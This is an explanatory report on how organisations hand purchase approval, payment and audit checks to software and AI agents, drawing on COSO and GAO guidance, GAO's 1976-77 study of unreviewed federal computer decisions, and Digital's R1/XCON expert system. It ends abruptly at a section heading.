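# Letting software approve spending and check audits: early cases and how they were overseen

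## Approvals, audits and the controls around them

Most organisations split control of their spending among several employees. One requests a purchase, another approves it, and people in other departments check that it arrived and that the bill is right. Auditors then examine whether these checks work and whether the resulting accounts are sound. Organisations have handed parts of this work to software since at least the 1970s. Since 2025 they have begun to hand some of it to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that choose their own steps and use tools to reach a goal someone has set.

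Accountants call the checking internal control, and in the United States two texts set out how it should work. One is the 2013 framework of COSO (the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission), a joint body of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO wrote it for companies, non-profits and government bodies of any size. The other comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and adapted COSO's framework to government. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which officials call the Green Book, defines internal control as a process that gives an organisation "reasonable assurance" of meeting its objectives, which are to run efficiently, report reliably and obey the law. GAO says only "reasonable" because even a well-designed system can fail through human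 error, bad judgement, managers who override the rules or employees who collude.

### One pump, from request to payment

Suppose a technician at a water company files a request for a 4,000-dollar pump and gives the reason for it. A supervisor may approve purchases of up to 5,000 dollars, and anything more expensive goes to the plant manager, so her request goes only to the supervisor. The 5,000 dollars is an approval limit, the amount above which a transaction must go to a person, or to a more senior person, before it proceeds. The limit keeps junior staff from committing large sums and lets senior staff focus on the purchases that could seriously harm the company.

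Once the supervisor agrees, a purchasing clerk sends the supplier a purchase order, the formal order that commits the company to pay once the pump arrives. Anyone can stop the purchase at no cost before the order is sent, but afterwards the company has to negotiate a cancellation. When the pump arrives, a storekeeper unpacks it and records the delivery. The supplier's invoice goes to the accounts department, where a clerk or a program checks that the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice agree. This check is called the three-way match. If the documents agree, the company pays and a bookkeeper records the payment.

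The match stops the company from paying $4,400 for a $4,000 pump, paying for two pumps when one arrived, or paying for a pump that was never shipped. Duplicate invoices are a separate risk, and GAO suggests tracking unique invoice and order numbers so that staff can spot them. But the match only compares records with each other, so all three documents will still agree if the plant never needed a pump, or if the buyer and the supplier agreed on an inflated price before the order went out.

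The records will also agree if one person writes them all. A supervisor who could approve the order, sign for the delivery and release the payment could pay a cousin's firm for a pump that never arrives. Segregation of duties guards against this by barring any one person or system from requesting, approving, paying for and recording the same transaction. GAO's version separates authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the goods. A dishonest supervisor then needs an accomplice, which makes theft harder but not impossible.

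A theft at Yale University's medical school shows how much an approval limit depends on separating the people who make purchases from those who approve them. The finance director of the school's emergency medicine department could both make and authorise purchases below 10,000 dollars. She ordered computers and other hardware, or had her staff order them, and stole 40 million dollars' worth, according to the IRS's *Former Yale Med School employee who stole 40 million dollars in electronics*. She typically split purchases into several orders to stay below the limit and avoid further approval, as Yale Daily News reported in *Former School of Medicine administrator sentenced to nine years in prison*. The scheme began as far back as 2013 and ran well into 2021, according to Michigan Public (2022). A judge sentenced her to 109 months in prison.

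If every order had stayed under the limit, spending 40 million dollars would have taken more than 4,000 orders. A three-way match would probably not have helped, since real suppliers shipped real goods and billed for them. A program that checks each order against a limit would also miss the total, unless someone also tells it to add up the orders.

Adding them up would be what GAO calls a detective control, which finds a problem after the event so that someone can correct it. Reconciling the company's books with its bank statement is another. Approval before an order goes out is a preventive control. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they generally cost less and work well against fraud and improper payments. Putting prevention first matters a good deal for software, which can send out a thousand purchase orders before anyone opens the monthly report.

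### Controls, internal audit and external audit

Every step in the pump purchase so far is part of the company's own controls, which managers design and staff operate in their daily work. Internal auditors test whether those controls work. They are employees or contractors of the organisation, but they normally report to the board or its audit committee so that the departments they examine cannot pressure them. An internal auditor might take fifty purchases from the past year, check that each had the right approval, and search the computer system for anyone who can both approve an order and pay for it. She would not judge whether the technician's pump was a good buy.

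External auditors come from an independent firm and give an opinion on whether the organisation's financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), the Singapore accounting institute's version of an international auditing standard, describes the auditor's aim as gathering enough suitable evidence to reduce audit risk to an acceptably low level. Audit risk is the chance of approving accounts that are materially wrong. It depends on the risk that the accounts contain a material error before the audit and on detection risk, the risk that the auditor's tests miss it.

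Textbooks often calculate audit risk by multiplying the chance of a material error in the accounts by the detection risk, which is the chance that the auditor's tests miss such an error. Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent and puts the chance of a material error at 20 per cent. Her detection risk can then be at most 25 per cent, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. If good controls bring the chance of an error down to 10 per cent, she can accept a detection risk of 50 per cent and do less testing. This is why an external auditor cares about how a company buys pumps, even if no single pump matters to the audit. A purchasing system that pays every invoice twice will make a large company's accounts misleading, whereas a single error of 4,000 dollars will not.

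Audits can also go wrong, so for some of them a qualified person outside the audit team reviews the team's main judgements before the firm issues its opinion. Auditors call this an engagement quality review.

### Four degrees of delegation

The scale below shows how much of this work software can take over, from least to most. It covers the purchase of the pump and a different kind of decision, whether to overhaul, upgrade or replace the old one.

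| Degree of delegation | Buying the 4,000-dollar pump | Upgrading or replacing the old pump |
|---|---|---|
| Software advises | It compares quotes and recommends a supplier; the supervisor decides | It reads the pump's sensors and tells an engineer that the bearings are wearing out |
| Software prepares, a person approves | It fills in the purchase order, which goes out when the supervisor signs | It drafts the overhaul job or the request for a new pump, and the engineer signs |
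| Software acts except where it sets a case aside | It approves and sends the order; the supervisor sees only purchases above the limit or with something odd about them | It books routine overhauls itself and passes replacements to the engineer |
| Software acts with no review | It orders, matches and pays, and nobody looks at the purchase | It books the crew, orders the new pump and retires the old one |

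Some finance executives want to keep preparing a payment separate from making it. Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, said in CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* that an AI system might prepare or initiate a payment request but should not automatically be able to approve and execute the payment. For large or unusual transactions, she would keep human approval or several independent authorisations mandatory. Kenneth Paqvalén, of the accounting-software firm Aptitude, wanted a person to approve AI-prepared bookkeeping entries before he would consider anything more autonomous. These are the opinions of a few executives, some of whom sell technology for finance, and not a survey of practice.

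A person who must review or approve the software's output at a set point before it takes effect is usually called a human in the loop. How much that person adds depends on what she looks at. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), which applies the 2013 framework to systems that generate text, code and other content, distinguishes two arrangements. In the first, AI matches bookkeeping entries to their supporting documents, and a manager approves the posting using only the AI's output. In the second, AI suggests the matches, and someone redoes the matching for all or a sample of the items before approving. COSO counts the first as reliance on the AI, at least where the control concerns financial reporting, and asks for the full standard of evidence: a record of the prompt, the configuration and the model version, a reason for the choice of samples, and proof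 that someone resolved the exceptions.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. COSO lists it among the risks of AI-made forecasts and chat assistants, and it can weaken any approval step. Redoing the software's work is slow, and a supervisor who has seen two hundred correct orders in a row has little reason to open the next one. The company may then believe that a person approves each order when in practice the software does.

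The third row of the table is exception review: people see only the cases the software sets aside, and the rest proceed unreviewed. The Green Book already provides for something similar. Under the heading of automated approvals, GAO describes systems that authorise lower-risk transactions without human intervention, while people review whatever the system flags. COSO gives the example of an AI agent that reconciles accounts and posts an entry by itself only when its confidence in a match exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else joins a queue for people, with enough context to judge it. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff sample the results afterwards. This is a sensible precaution because the threshold helps determine which cases reviewers see.

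When people review only the invoices that software flags, they miss the errors it fails to detect. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month and its software flags 300 for review. If half of one per cent of the other 9,700 are wrong, the company pays about 48 bad invoices a month, however carefully staff check the 300. Generative AI makes this worse in one respect, since it can be, in COSO's words, "confidently wrong", in which case a confidence threshold lets the error through.

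In one of COSO's teaching cases, an accounting team used AI to record expected expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the model did not detect the change, and the monthly expense went unrecorded. The exception queue did not flag the omission. Staff found it at the end of the month when they compared the figures with what they expected, a check that did not depend on the model detecting the change. COSO also describes the opposite failure, in which a wrong currency setting caused so many false exceptions that a company closed its monthly books two days late.

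With no review at all, no one checks even the flagged cases. In GAO's description of automated approvals, people still review those cases, but GAO had already written in 1976 about federal computers that started actions without anyone reviewing them, which it called automated decisionmaking. A company that doesn't review orders before payment can still cap the software's monthly spending, restrict it to approved suppliers, or audit a sample later. These controls limit the loss and help someone find it, but they do not stop an individual wrong order.

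Equipment decisions fit the same scale but are harder to check. A wrong invoice conflicts with some other document, but a recommendation to replace a pump is a forecast, and following it destroys much of the evidence. If the company scraps a pump that would have run for five more years, nothing reveals the mistake, whereas a missed breakdown floods the plant. A company that learns only from its visible errors will therefore drift towards replacing things too early. COSO recommends comparing forecasts with outcomes and setting acceptable rates for false alarms and misses. For pumps, that means stripping down some of the replaced ones to see how worn they were.

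### Separate duties and an audit trail

Segregation of duties developed for people, who work separately and have their own reasons to be honest. If one AI agent requests a purchase, approves it, matches the invoice and releases the payment, duties are no longer segregated, even if the company's system still shows four steps. Splitting the steps among four agents may not fix this. Berkon told CFO Upside that several agents do not necessarily provide independent oversight if they share the same permissions or vulnerabilities. Four copies of one model may well misread a forged invoice in the same way.

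The people who configure the software should also be separate from those who approve what it produces. An employee who can raise the agent's approval limit from 5,000 to 50,000 dollars can in effect approve every order in between. COSO calls for this separation and for documented approval of any change to prompts or thresholds.

An audit trail lets someone reconstruct later what was decided, by whom or what, and on which evidence. If the pump were bought on paper, a signed request, an order, a delivery note and an invoice would be enough. A program with fixed rules adds little difficulty, because an auditor can give it the same order again and get the same result. A language model may answer differently the second time, and its vendor may have updated it since. COSO therefore asks organisations to log prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version and its settings where the stakes are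 significant, and to keep full trails for entries that software posts unattended.

The audit trail also has to identify a responsible person. COSO recommends that each AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for its results. Paqvalén bluntly accepted responsibility for a wrong number, saying "it's still my name on the financial statements".

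## Federal computers that ordered and paid without review, 1976–77

Federal computers were issuing more than 1.7 billion payments, bills, orders and notices a year without anyone checking them, according to GAO's *Improvements Needed in Managing Automated Decisionmaking by Computers Throughout the Federal Government* (1976). GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, found that no one kept a list of these systems and that they had no established name, so it called them automated decisionmaking applications.

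GAO used the term for programs that start an action by applying criteria that managers have set and programmers have coded. Many of these actions take effect without human review. In GAO's example, a customer requests an item from a stockroom, and the computer subtracts it from the stock on hand. If the balance falls below the reorder point, the level at which the agency buys more, the computer works out a quantity and issues a purchase order. Managers might have every order over $5,000 sent to an employee and let the computer release the rest. This is exception review with an approval limit as the test, which GAO called "management by exception".

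GAO left out systems if people reviewed every recommendation before anyone acted on it. It also left out information systems for managers and most mathematical models. Whether a program counted therefore depended on what the staff did with its output. For example, a reordering program that sent orders straight to suppliers would be on the list, but not if a clerk had to approve each order first.

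### What the survey counted

GAO sent a questionnaire to 15 agencies that used computers heavily. Almost all replied with examples, and the armed services and the Defense Supply Agency supplied 55 of the 128. Some agencies described only a few typical systems, and many had no figures for volume or value, so the true totals were higher than those GAO could add up.

The computers authorised 26 billion dollars in payments, not counting payroll, and sent bills for 10 billion. They also issued orders to buy, ship, repair or dispose of material worth 8 billion dollars. GAO (1977) later put the total at over 40 billion dollars. That figure needs some care because it combines money agencies paid, money they billed, and the value of goods that a computer merely sent from one depot to another.

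GAO counted purchase orders and supply requisitions together, at 28 million a year worth $4.456 billion, or about $159 each on average. A review threshold of $5,000 would never flag orders of that size, yet an error that added $20 to each order would cost $560 million a year.

People reviewed none of the actions in 35 of the 128 applications. They reviewed no more than a tenth of the actions in another 42, and more than half in only 14. When agencies set cases aside for people to review, it was most often because the amount exceeded a limit, a reason they cited 43 times. They cited the critical nature of the action 28 times, and health and safety 10 times.

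Some of the unreviewed actions were hard to undo. When military units reported surplus stock, a Defense Supply Agency program compared the agency's inventory with expected demand, then issued instructions to return the goods, with or without credit, or dispose of them. In one year, two of the agency's six supply centres issued 62,000 disposal instructions without review, for material worth 24 million dollars. GAO did not report how many of these were mistakes. Finding out would have required waiting to see whether the agency had to buy the same goods again.

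GAO believed that most of the computers' decisions were correct. Its evidence of bad decisions came from 32 internal audit reports that seven agencies had produced over 23 months. Only 13 of those reports gave a dollar figure for the errors, and together they came to tens of millions of dollars a year. GAO concluded that the cost might be hundreds of millions, but added that nobody knew the figure. The following year it dropped that qualification and wrote that wrong decisions had cost the government hundreds of millions. The audits support the lower figure, and the higher one is a plausible guess about all the systems that no one had audited.

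### The Navy's overhaul program

Until April 1974 the Navy's manager for aircraft spares used a program to decide which worn components to overhaul. The program compared the stock on hand with expected needs and chose the components, quantities, depot and priority, from 0 for the most urgent work to 3 for the least. The depots planned their work from the results, which they received on punched cards. In one year the Navy spent about 145 million dollars overhauling components worth 797 million, mostly based on this program's output.

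The Naval Audit Service found several faults in the program, and GAO traced how they had arisen. One was that the program double-counted some quantities. It included them in a figure used to calculate priority 1 needs, then counted them again for priorities 2 and 3. The designers had overlooked the overlap.

The program also overstated how many components the Navy used, in two ways. First, it could subtract certain quantities from recorded usage only if the unit submitting the record had filled in a particular field. Some units left the field blank, and the program accepted their records because the designer had not included an edit check, an instruction that rejects incomplete or implausible data. Second, when a customer cancelled an order, the program still counted the cancelled quantity as past use. The designer had assumed that cancellations would be rare.

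If a squadron orders ten fuel pumps and then cancels six, the program still records a demand for ten, forecasts similar demand in future and schedules overhauls to match. The depot would not notice the error, because a card for ten pumps looks like any other, and it finishes with six working pumps that nobody needs yet. All the faults pushed the numbers up, so they could not cancel each other out as random errors might. The depots never had the capacity to do all the work on the cards, which limited the waste but also means that needless overhauls may have delayed necessary ones.

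The auditors estimated that unnecessary and premature overhauls cost millions of dollars. Navy officials disputed the figures but accepted that the faults were real. By then the Navy had replaced the program. GAO thought the new one could have the same faults but did not test it.

Navy auditors had pointed out the problem with cancelled orders in 1969, in the supply system whose records several automated programs used. Navy officials agreed that it needed fixing but said other work would delay them until 1971. They still had not fixed it when GAO looked in 1972. GAO estimated that the files then held about $34 million of nonexistent demand, which led the Navy to make about $10 million of unnecessary purchases and repairs a year. Automated programs started at least $3 million of these. In June 1974, after GAO had reported on the problem and the Department of Defense had stepped in, the Navy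 set up a high-priority project to correct it.

Navy officials gave three reasons for the five-year delay. They had disagreed about whether every cancelled order should reduce recorded demand, and higher headquarters had kept the programmers busy with other work. The inventory offices had also not pushed hard for a correction, since lower recorded demand could have meant smaller budgets. That last reason is the most troubling, because those offices were best placed to notice the error. If the error cost about the same each year, the delay wasted about 50 million dollars.

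### Missing and wrong codes

The Navy's faults lay mostly in the design of the software, but at the Veterans Administration (VA) a clerk's omission was enough to cause overpayments. The VA made monthly payments to more than 185,000 veterans who were learning a trade on the job. The rate fell every six months because trainees' wages were expected to rise as they learned. A program calculated the rates and issued about 1.4 million cheques a year, worth more than $225 million in total, without review.

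When a veteran joined the scheme, a clerk filled in an original award form. When a veteran returned after a break or gained a dependant, the clerk filled in a supplemental form and had to enter code 77 under "change reason" so that the program would schedule the six-monthly reductions. Without the code, the program paid the highest rate for the whole of the training.

VA auditors tested 121 supplemental forms and found that 22 of them, from ten different offices, lacked the code. They estimated potential overpayments of $700,000. Possible explanations for the omissions included fatigue and new staff who needed more training, but the program also had no edit check to reject a form without the code, because the designer had overlooked it. GAO counted the case as both a data problem and a software problem. That seems right, because clerks will always leave some boxes empty and the software could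 have caught this with little effort.

The VA had people review education payments above a certain amount. This would have caught few veterans who were still on the starting rate in their second year, because their cheques were no bigger than a new trainee's. GAO considered the review of limited value for finding costly, recurring faults because some kinds of transaction would never be reviewed.

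At one Army agency, the computer failed to pick out the cases that managers had rightly chosen for review. Its program handled at least 250,000 requests for supplies a year and passed about 35 per cent of them to staff. All requests for radioactive items had to go to an item manager, who made sure that the customer was authorised to receive the item and knew that it was radioactive and which safeguards to use. The program identified these items by a code 8 in the Army's master file.

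The Army Audit Agency checked the codes on 86 radioactive items and found that 29 were wrong. Eleven items had the code for scarce, costly or highly technical goods, and the other 18 had a zero, the code for goods that needed no special handling. Most of the 29 had been in the supply system for 4 to 13 years. In one year the computer automatically filled at least 38 requests for wrongly coded items, sending 423 units to Army customers and foreign governments. The auditors doubted whether the recipients should have had them or knew that they were radioactive. A later Army study found that the recipients could use them safely.

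Army officials could not say for certain why the codes were wrong. The item managers might not have understood the coding rules, or the agency's health physicist might never have told them the items were radioactive. Either way, those 38 requests never reached the item managers.

Elsewhere in the Army, inventory control points had instructions to make sure a person reviewed every cross-country shipment before a computer released it, because the Army wanted to supply Europe from east coast depots and the Pacific from west coast depots. At three of the five control points that auditors examined, nobody had built the review into the software. The auditors blamed faulty depot selection for $900,000 a year in extra transport and $1.3 million in extra stock.

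### Why auditors seldom looked

Internal auditors had found all of these faults, but GAO concluded they had probably missed many more. It questioned nine internal audit groups. Some rarely examined program logic because they lacked the expertise, and none had a list of its agency's automated systems or a schedule for testing the systems' decisions. The auditors planned their work by function, such as procurement or payroll, and returned to each function every two to eight years, even if it had since been automated. GAO thought many systems went unaudited for long periods and some might never be audited.

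Between audits, the VA and the Navy relied mainly on complaints from staff or from people affected by a bad decision. Complaints are a poor way to find overpayments. Veterans will probably write to the VA if their cheques are too small, but they may not notice or report an overpayment. Similarly, the Navy's depots had no reason to complain when they received more working parts than they needed.

The Social Security Administration did better, with a monitoring group that continuously drew random samples of its computers' output. Officials told GAO that this sampling had found errors in design, programming and data that led to wrong payments. They could not say how many errors there were or how much they had cost, because the agency did not keep those figures. The supplemental security income program, which pays benefits to poor people who are old or disabled, ran at first without full monitoring.

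Air Force auditors examined some systems before they went into use and found the same kinds of mistake that auditors elsewhere had found only in live systems. Errors cost least to fix at that stage, although the Air Force never worked out how much it had saved. Its deputy director of data automation supported independent reviews but wanted separate teams of designers to do them, with auditors coming in soon after launch. That arrangement would also spare auditors from later having to judge a design they had helped approve.

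Ordinary testing could not replace such reviews. The Navy's new overhaul program had more than 64,800 lines of code and at least 630 decision points, and even ten independent yes-or-no decisions produce 1,024 combinations. Most agencies could not be sure that their tests had run every line of a program at least once. A program that worked as its designer intended would also pass its tests even if the designer had misunderstood the work. When GAO asked people with software design experience what caused faulty decisions, 251 of 257 blamed poor communication between users, designers and programmers to at least a moderate degree.

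### Recommendations and replies

GAO asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, to make every agency identify which of its computers acted without review. The agencies would then examine enough of the automatic decisions to learn whether the computers were making mistakes. For any new system, they would have someone independent review the design, test the system before it started, and keep testing its decisions once it was running. GAO also wanted technical guidelines from the National Bureau of Standards and better training for managers and auditors. Because of the Navy's five-year delay, it proposed that agencies rank software corrections partly by what each error would cost if left uncorrected.

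Officials generally agreed on the problems but not on who should deal with them. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare objected that a government-wide inventory would produce an enormous pile of reports on hundreds of systems, and that no central office could use the reports. It wanted each agency to weigh the expected cost of errors against the cost of preventing them, so that a minor system would not get the same scrutiny as one that paid pensions.

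The Department of Defense answered that most of its automated systems fitted GAO's definition, and that it controlled them more tightly than its manual ones. It asked GAO to drop the recommendations and let each agency review its own rules. The claim of tighter control has some merit, since a program, unlike a tired clerk, applies its checks to every transaction. But in the Navy and Army cases, which came from the same department, the checks were missing or the codes were wrong.

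In its draft, GAO proposed that the General Services Administration (GSA) write the policy and collect the agencies' reports. GSA praised the study but suggested that the Bureau of Standards write the guidelines instead. GAO then moved the oversight role to OMB. The head of the Bureau's computer institute agreed to the guidelines and said the Bureau would ask for money to write them. OMB officials agreed informally that policy guidance was appropriate.

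EDP Analyzer (1977), a trade newsletter on data processing, soon reported the findings to business readers. Computer auditing within the government seems to have improved slowly. In May 1977, GAO (1977) noted that auditors at the Department of Defense, the largest user of computers, had received only modest training in it. In September, GAO published *Computer Auditing in the Executive Departments: Not Enough Is Being Done* (1977).

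### Officers who vouched for payments they could not check

Before the US government pays a bill, a certifying officer has to vouch that the payment is legal and correct, and may have to repay the money personally if it is not. In the military, disbursing officers both certified and made payments. By 1977, computers had made it close to impossible to vouch for payments this way. The government was paying out $700 billion a year, and GAO's *New Methods Needed for Checking Payments Made by Computers* (1977) found that the officers often could not examine the documents that showed whether a payment was proper.

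*Assuring Accurate and Legal Payments*, a study that followed from GAO's report, traced officers' personal liability for payments to a law of 1789. The study came from the Joint Financial Management Improvement Program (JFMIP), which GAO ran with OMB, the Treasury and the federal personnel office. Under an 1894 law, an officer whose payment the auditors questioned had to prove that it was proper, get the money back, repay it himself or ask Congress to excuse him. The Certifying Officers Act of 1941 made the officer responsible for the facts on each voucher, the document that supports a payment. At that time, clerks under the officer's supervision compared every voucher with the contract, delivery record or time sheet behind it.

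JFMIP studied 36 payment systems. One of them paid more than 200,000 employees a total of over $4 billion a year. Supervisors signed the time sheets, and about 280 field offices sent the hours to a central computer. The certifying officer at the computer centre saw none of the time sheets and certified the payroll from control totals, which are sums that a computer prints so that staff can check whether any records were lost or changed. Control totals can't reveal that a supervisor signed for forty hours nobody worked, because the false hours are included in every total. The field offices checked the pay statements after payday and corrected errors in a later pay period.

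JFMIP thought it unrealistic to hold only the certifying officers responsible when the outcome depended on so many other people. It proposed that each payment system have an assurance officer. This officer would collect regular confirmations from the managers of design, data entry and processing, and tell the certifying officers whether they could rely on the system. Negligent staff could face anything from a reprimand to dismissal. If the system proved unreliable, the assurance officer would have to certify every payment until it was fixed.

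The proposal would have given some of the responsibility to people who could change the software. Its weakness is that managers would be vouching for their own work, and the Navy's inventory offices had shown how an error can benefit the people who should report it. JFMIP added periodic independent audits, which help with this only if they happen more often than every two to eight years. In its 1977 report, GAO had asked for something simpler, that each agency review every year whether its payment systems and their controls worked.

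The law has kept the certifying officer responsible. According to GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003), the latest statement of the rules cited here, automation does not change the officer's liability, which arises automatically when an improper payment goes out. The officer may rely on a computer system but must have reason to believe that its main controls work. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can excuse an officer who relied on official records and could not have discovered the actual facts with reasonable diligence. A 1982 law requires agency heads to evaluate their agencies' internal controls periodically.

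### Permission to check only a sample

Congress, in *Public Law 88-521* (1964), had already let agencies examine a statistical sample of vouchers for less than 100 dollars instead of every one. A certifying officer who followed the sampling procedure in good faith was not liable for a bad voucher that the sample missed, provided the officer and the agency tried diligently to recover the money.

Inflation soon pushed many vouchers above the 100-dollar limit. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 12113 General Accounting Office Act of 1974* (1974), the file officials prepared for the president before he signed the bill, estimated that sampling was saving more than 1.5 million dollars a year and could save more with a higher limit. The act replaced the fixed limit with one set by the Comptroller General. By 2003 the limit was 2,500 dollars, and agencies had to examine every voucher above it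 unless GAO granted an exception.

The need for a limit follows from GAO's test. Sampling is worthwhile if the cost of examining the sample plus the expected losses on unexamined vouchers is less than the cost of examining everything. Suppose an agency has 10,000 vouchers and examining each one costs 5 dollars, or 50,000 dollars in all. A sample of 500 costs 2,500 dollars. If 1 per cent of the other 9,500 are wrong and each error loses 50 dollars, the agency loses 4,750 dollars and is far better off sampling. If each error loses 5,000 dollars, it loses 475,000 dollars and should have examined every voucher.

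In 2003 the Department of Defense asked to raise the limit to $500,000 for contract payments. Its payment centre in Columbus, Ohio, handled about 78,000 invoices a month, worth $7.2 billion. A computer system paid about 35,000 of them automatically after they passed its edit checks, and some 120 examiners and supervisors prepared the other 43,000 by hand. A small separate team then used its judgement to pick about 1,500 a month to recheck. Under the new plan this team would review every hand-prepared invoice of $500,000 or more and a random sample of all the others. Automatic payments of any size would be reviewed only if they fell in the sample, so the computer could have paid an invoice for several million dollars that no one had examined.

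GAO refused, so officers who relied on the plan would still have been personally liable. The department had based its expected savings of 4.2 million dollars a year on the team's earlier checks, which found at least one error in 2,019 of 15,021 invoices (13.4 per cent). The department had not shown how the team chose those invoices, so GAO could not apply the rate to the rest. GAO also suspected that the department had based the size of the new sample on how many staff were available, without first deciding how many errors it could accept.

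GAO's criticism of the statistics was fair, but the refusal left in place an arrangement under which the team reviewed 6.5 per cent of the money going out each month. Under the plan it would have reviewed more than 53 per cent. The 13.4 per cent came entirely from invoices that people had prepared by hand, and the department offered no comparable figure for the ones that its computer paid automatically.

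### How much a sample can show

Suppose an auditor draws 300 orders at random from the 28 million that federal computers issued each year, traces each one back to its original documents and finds no errors. If the share of wrong orders is *p*, the chance that all 300 are right is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1 per cent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. An error rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same upper limit.

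A sample of 300 orders with no errors is still compatible with about 280,000 wrong orders a year, or 1 per cent of 28 million. At the average value of 159 dollars, those orders would be worth about 45 million dollars. They could be worth much more, because a sample that gives every order the same chance of selection puts an upper limit on the number of errors but not on their value. The auditor would need a clean sample of about 30,000 to lower that limit to 2,800 wrong orders. A single error among the original 300 would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

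The size of the sample depends very little on whether an agency issues one million orders or 28 million. It depends heavily on how rare the fault is, as the VA and Army cases show:

| Fault | Share of cases affected | Random sample that gives a 95 per cent chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| VA supplemental forms without code 77 | 18 per cent | 15 forms |
| A fault in one order out of a hundred | 1 per cent | about 300 orders |
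| Wrongly coded radioactive items that the Army's computer released | about 0.02 per cent | about 13,000 requests |

If the VA auditors' 121 forms were typical, anyone who had checked fifteen forms at random would very probably have found the missing code. They would have had to look at the forms themselves, because the computer's payment records would have shown a valid rate and a matching cheque.

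The Army figure assumes that the 38 releases were spread over the roughly 162,500 requests a year that the computer filled without review. A random sample of 300 of those requests would have had about a 7 per cent chance of including any of the 38. The Army's auditors found the fault by looking up the code for each of the 86 radioactive items.

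## Expert systems that checked orders and credit in the 1980s

An auditor who wanted to know why a Navy computer had scheduled an overhaul had to trace the reason through program code. By contrast, many of the expert systems that companies began to use in the 1980s held a specialist's knowledge as separate rules that people could read one at a time. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, defined these systems as programs that apply substantial knowledge of a particular field to solve problems, and warned that the name encouraged unrealistic expectations. Two such systems took over work from experienced staff, one checking customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, and the other assessing unusual card charges at American Express.

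### A rule for a missing power supply

Digital let customers choose their own parts, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Its VAX-11/780 computer could take about 420 components, and a typical system had around 90. Some orders combined parts that would not work together, and others left out something essential. According to *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a Digital employee, the company's technical editors checked the orders and gave instructions for assembly, which caused a bottleneck. Several attempts to write a conventional program for the job had failed.

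In December 1978 John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on R1, which Digital later called XCON. R1 took a customer's order, added or substituted parts until the machine would work, and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled it. One of its rules, which McDermott (1980), in *R1*, translated into English, applied while the program was assigning power supplies. In slightly simpler words:

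- **If** a circuit module is in a known position in a cabinet,
- and the cabinet has room for a power supply for that position,
- and no power supply on the order is still free,
- and R1 knows which voltage and frequency the customer's parts use,
- **then** add a matching power supply.

Suppose a customer orders three modules that each need a power supply but lists only two supplies. Once R1 has used both, all four conditions hold for the third module, so the program adds another supply. A supply is now available, so a different rule applies and puts it in the cabinet. The program repeats this cycle until no rule applies. If several rules apply at once, it uses the one that matches the most facts, so a rule for a special case overrides the general one. In 20 sample runs, an average order took about 1,050 cycles and two and a half minutes of computing.

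By April 1980 R1 had 772 rules, and 127 of them dealt with missing parts, mostly by adding them. A few rules removed parts instead. For example, if an order had more than two memory controllers, R1 left out the extra ones and wrote a note to the salesperson.

### The acceptance test and the first year

Digital tested R1 in October and November 1979 on the company's 50 most recent orders. Six experts examined the results, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers usually worked out. McDermott recounted in *The Formative Years* that the experts thought R1 would probably do the job better than people, whose attention lapses.

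The test only moderately supports that view. McDermott reported no error rate for technical editors working on the same orders, so there was nothing to compare R1's mistakes with. He and a Digital engineer also corrected the program after every ten orders, so the last ten tested a better version than the first ten. If each mistake was in a different order, R1 got 38 of the 50 right, or 76 per cent, just above the 75 per cent Digital had been promised.

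Fifty orders were also too few to reveal rare faults. A fault that affected one order in a hundred would have had about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in the test. Nearly a third of the rules were never used in McDermott's 20 sample runs, so those runs could not show whether those rules were correct.

Digital began using R1 in January 1980. At the assembly plant, the former technical editor for these machines became R1's "supervisor" and checked every diagram before passing it to the technicians. Some regional sales offices also began to run R1 on the day they took an order, to find missing parts early, because assembly might be nine months away. In his April report, McDermott wrote that experts had examined more than 300 orders since the test and found all but nine acceptable.

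The results then got much worse. From May to December 1980, while R1 spread to all of Digital's American assembly plants, supervisors filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups:

| Cause of the report | Approximate share of all orders |
|---|---|
| Wrong description of a component | 8 per cent |
| Wrong rule | 8 per cent |
| Missing rule | 8 per cent |
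| Wrong data entered for the order | 8 per cent |
| No fault: the supervisor was mistaken | 8 per cent |

On these figures, R1's own rules and data were at fault in roughly a quarter of orders, although Digital had expected it to get at least 90 per cent right. McDermott blamed inexperience, since R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Orders had also become more complex, and in October Digital extended R1 to a second model of computer. Reassuringly, supervisors complained even about correct diagrams, so they were evidently reading them and not just signing them off.

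McDermott worried that R1's supporters still thought of it as an ordinary program that would one day be free of errors. He expected it to keep making occasional mistakes, as human experts do, and wondered whether a large company would be "emotionally prepared" to give much responsibility to software it knew was fallible.

Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated 25 million dollars a year. At that accuracy, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders would have been wrong, and probably more, because the early results were worse. These figures are second-hand and hard to compare with those from 1980, which count complaints rather than confirmed errors.

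### Who decides what the customer needs

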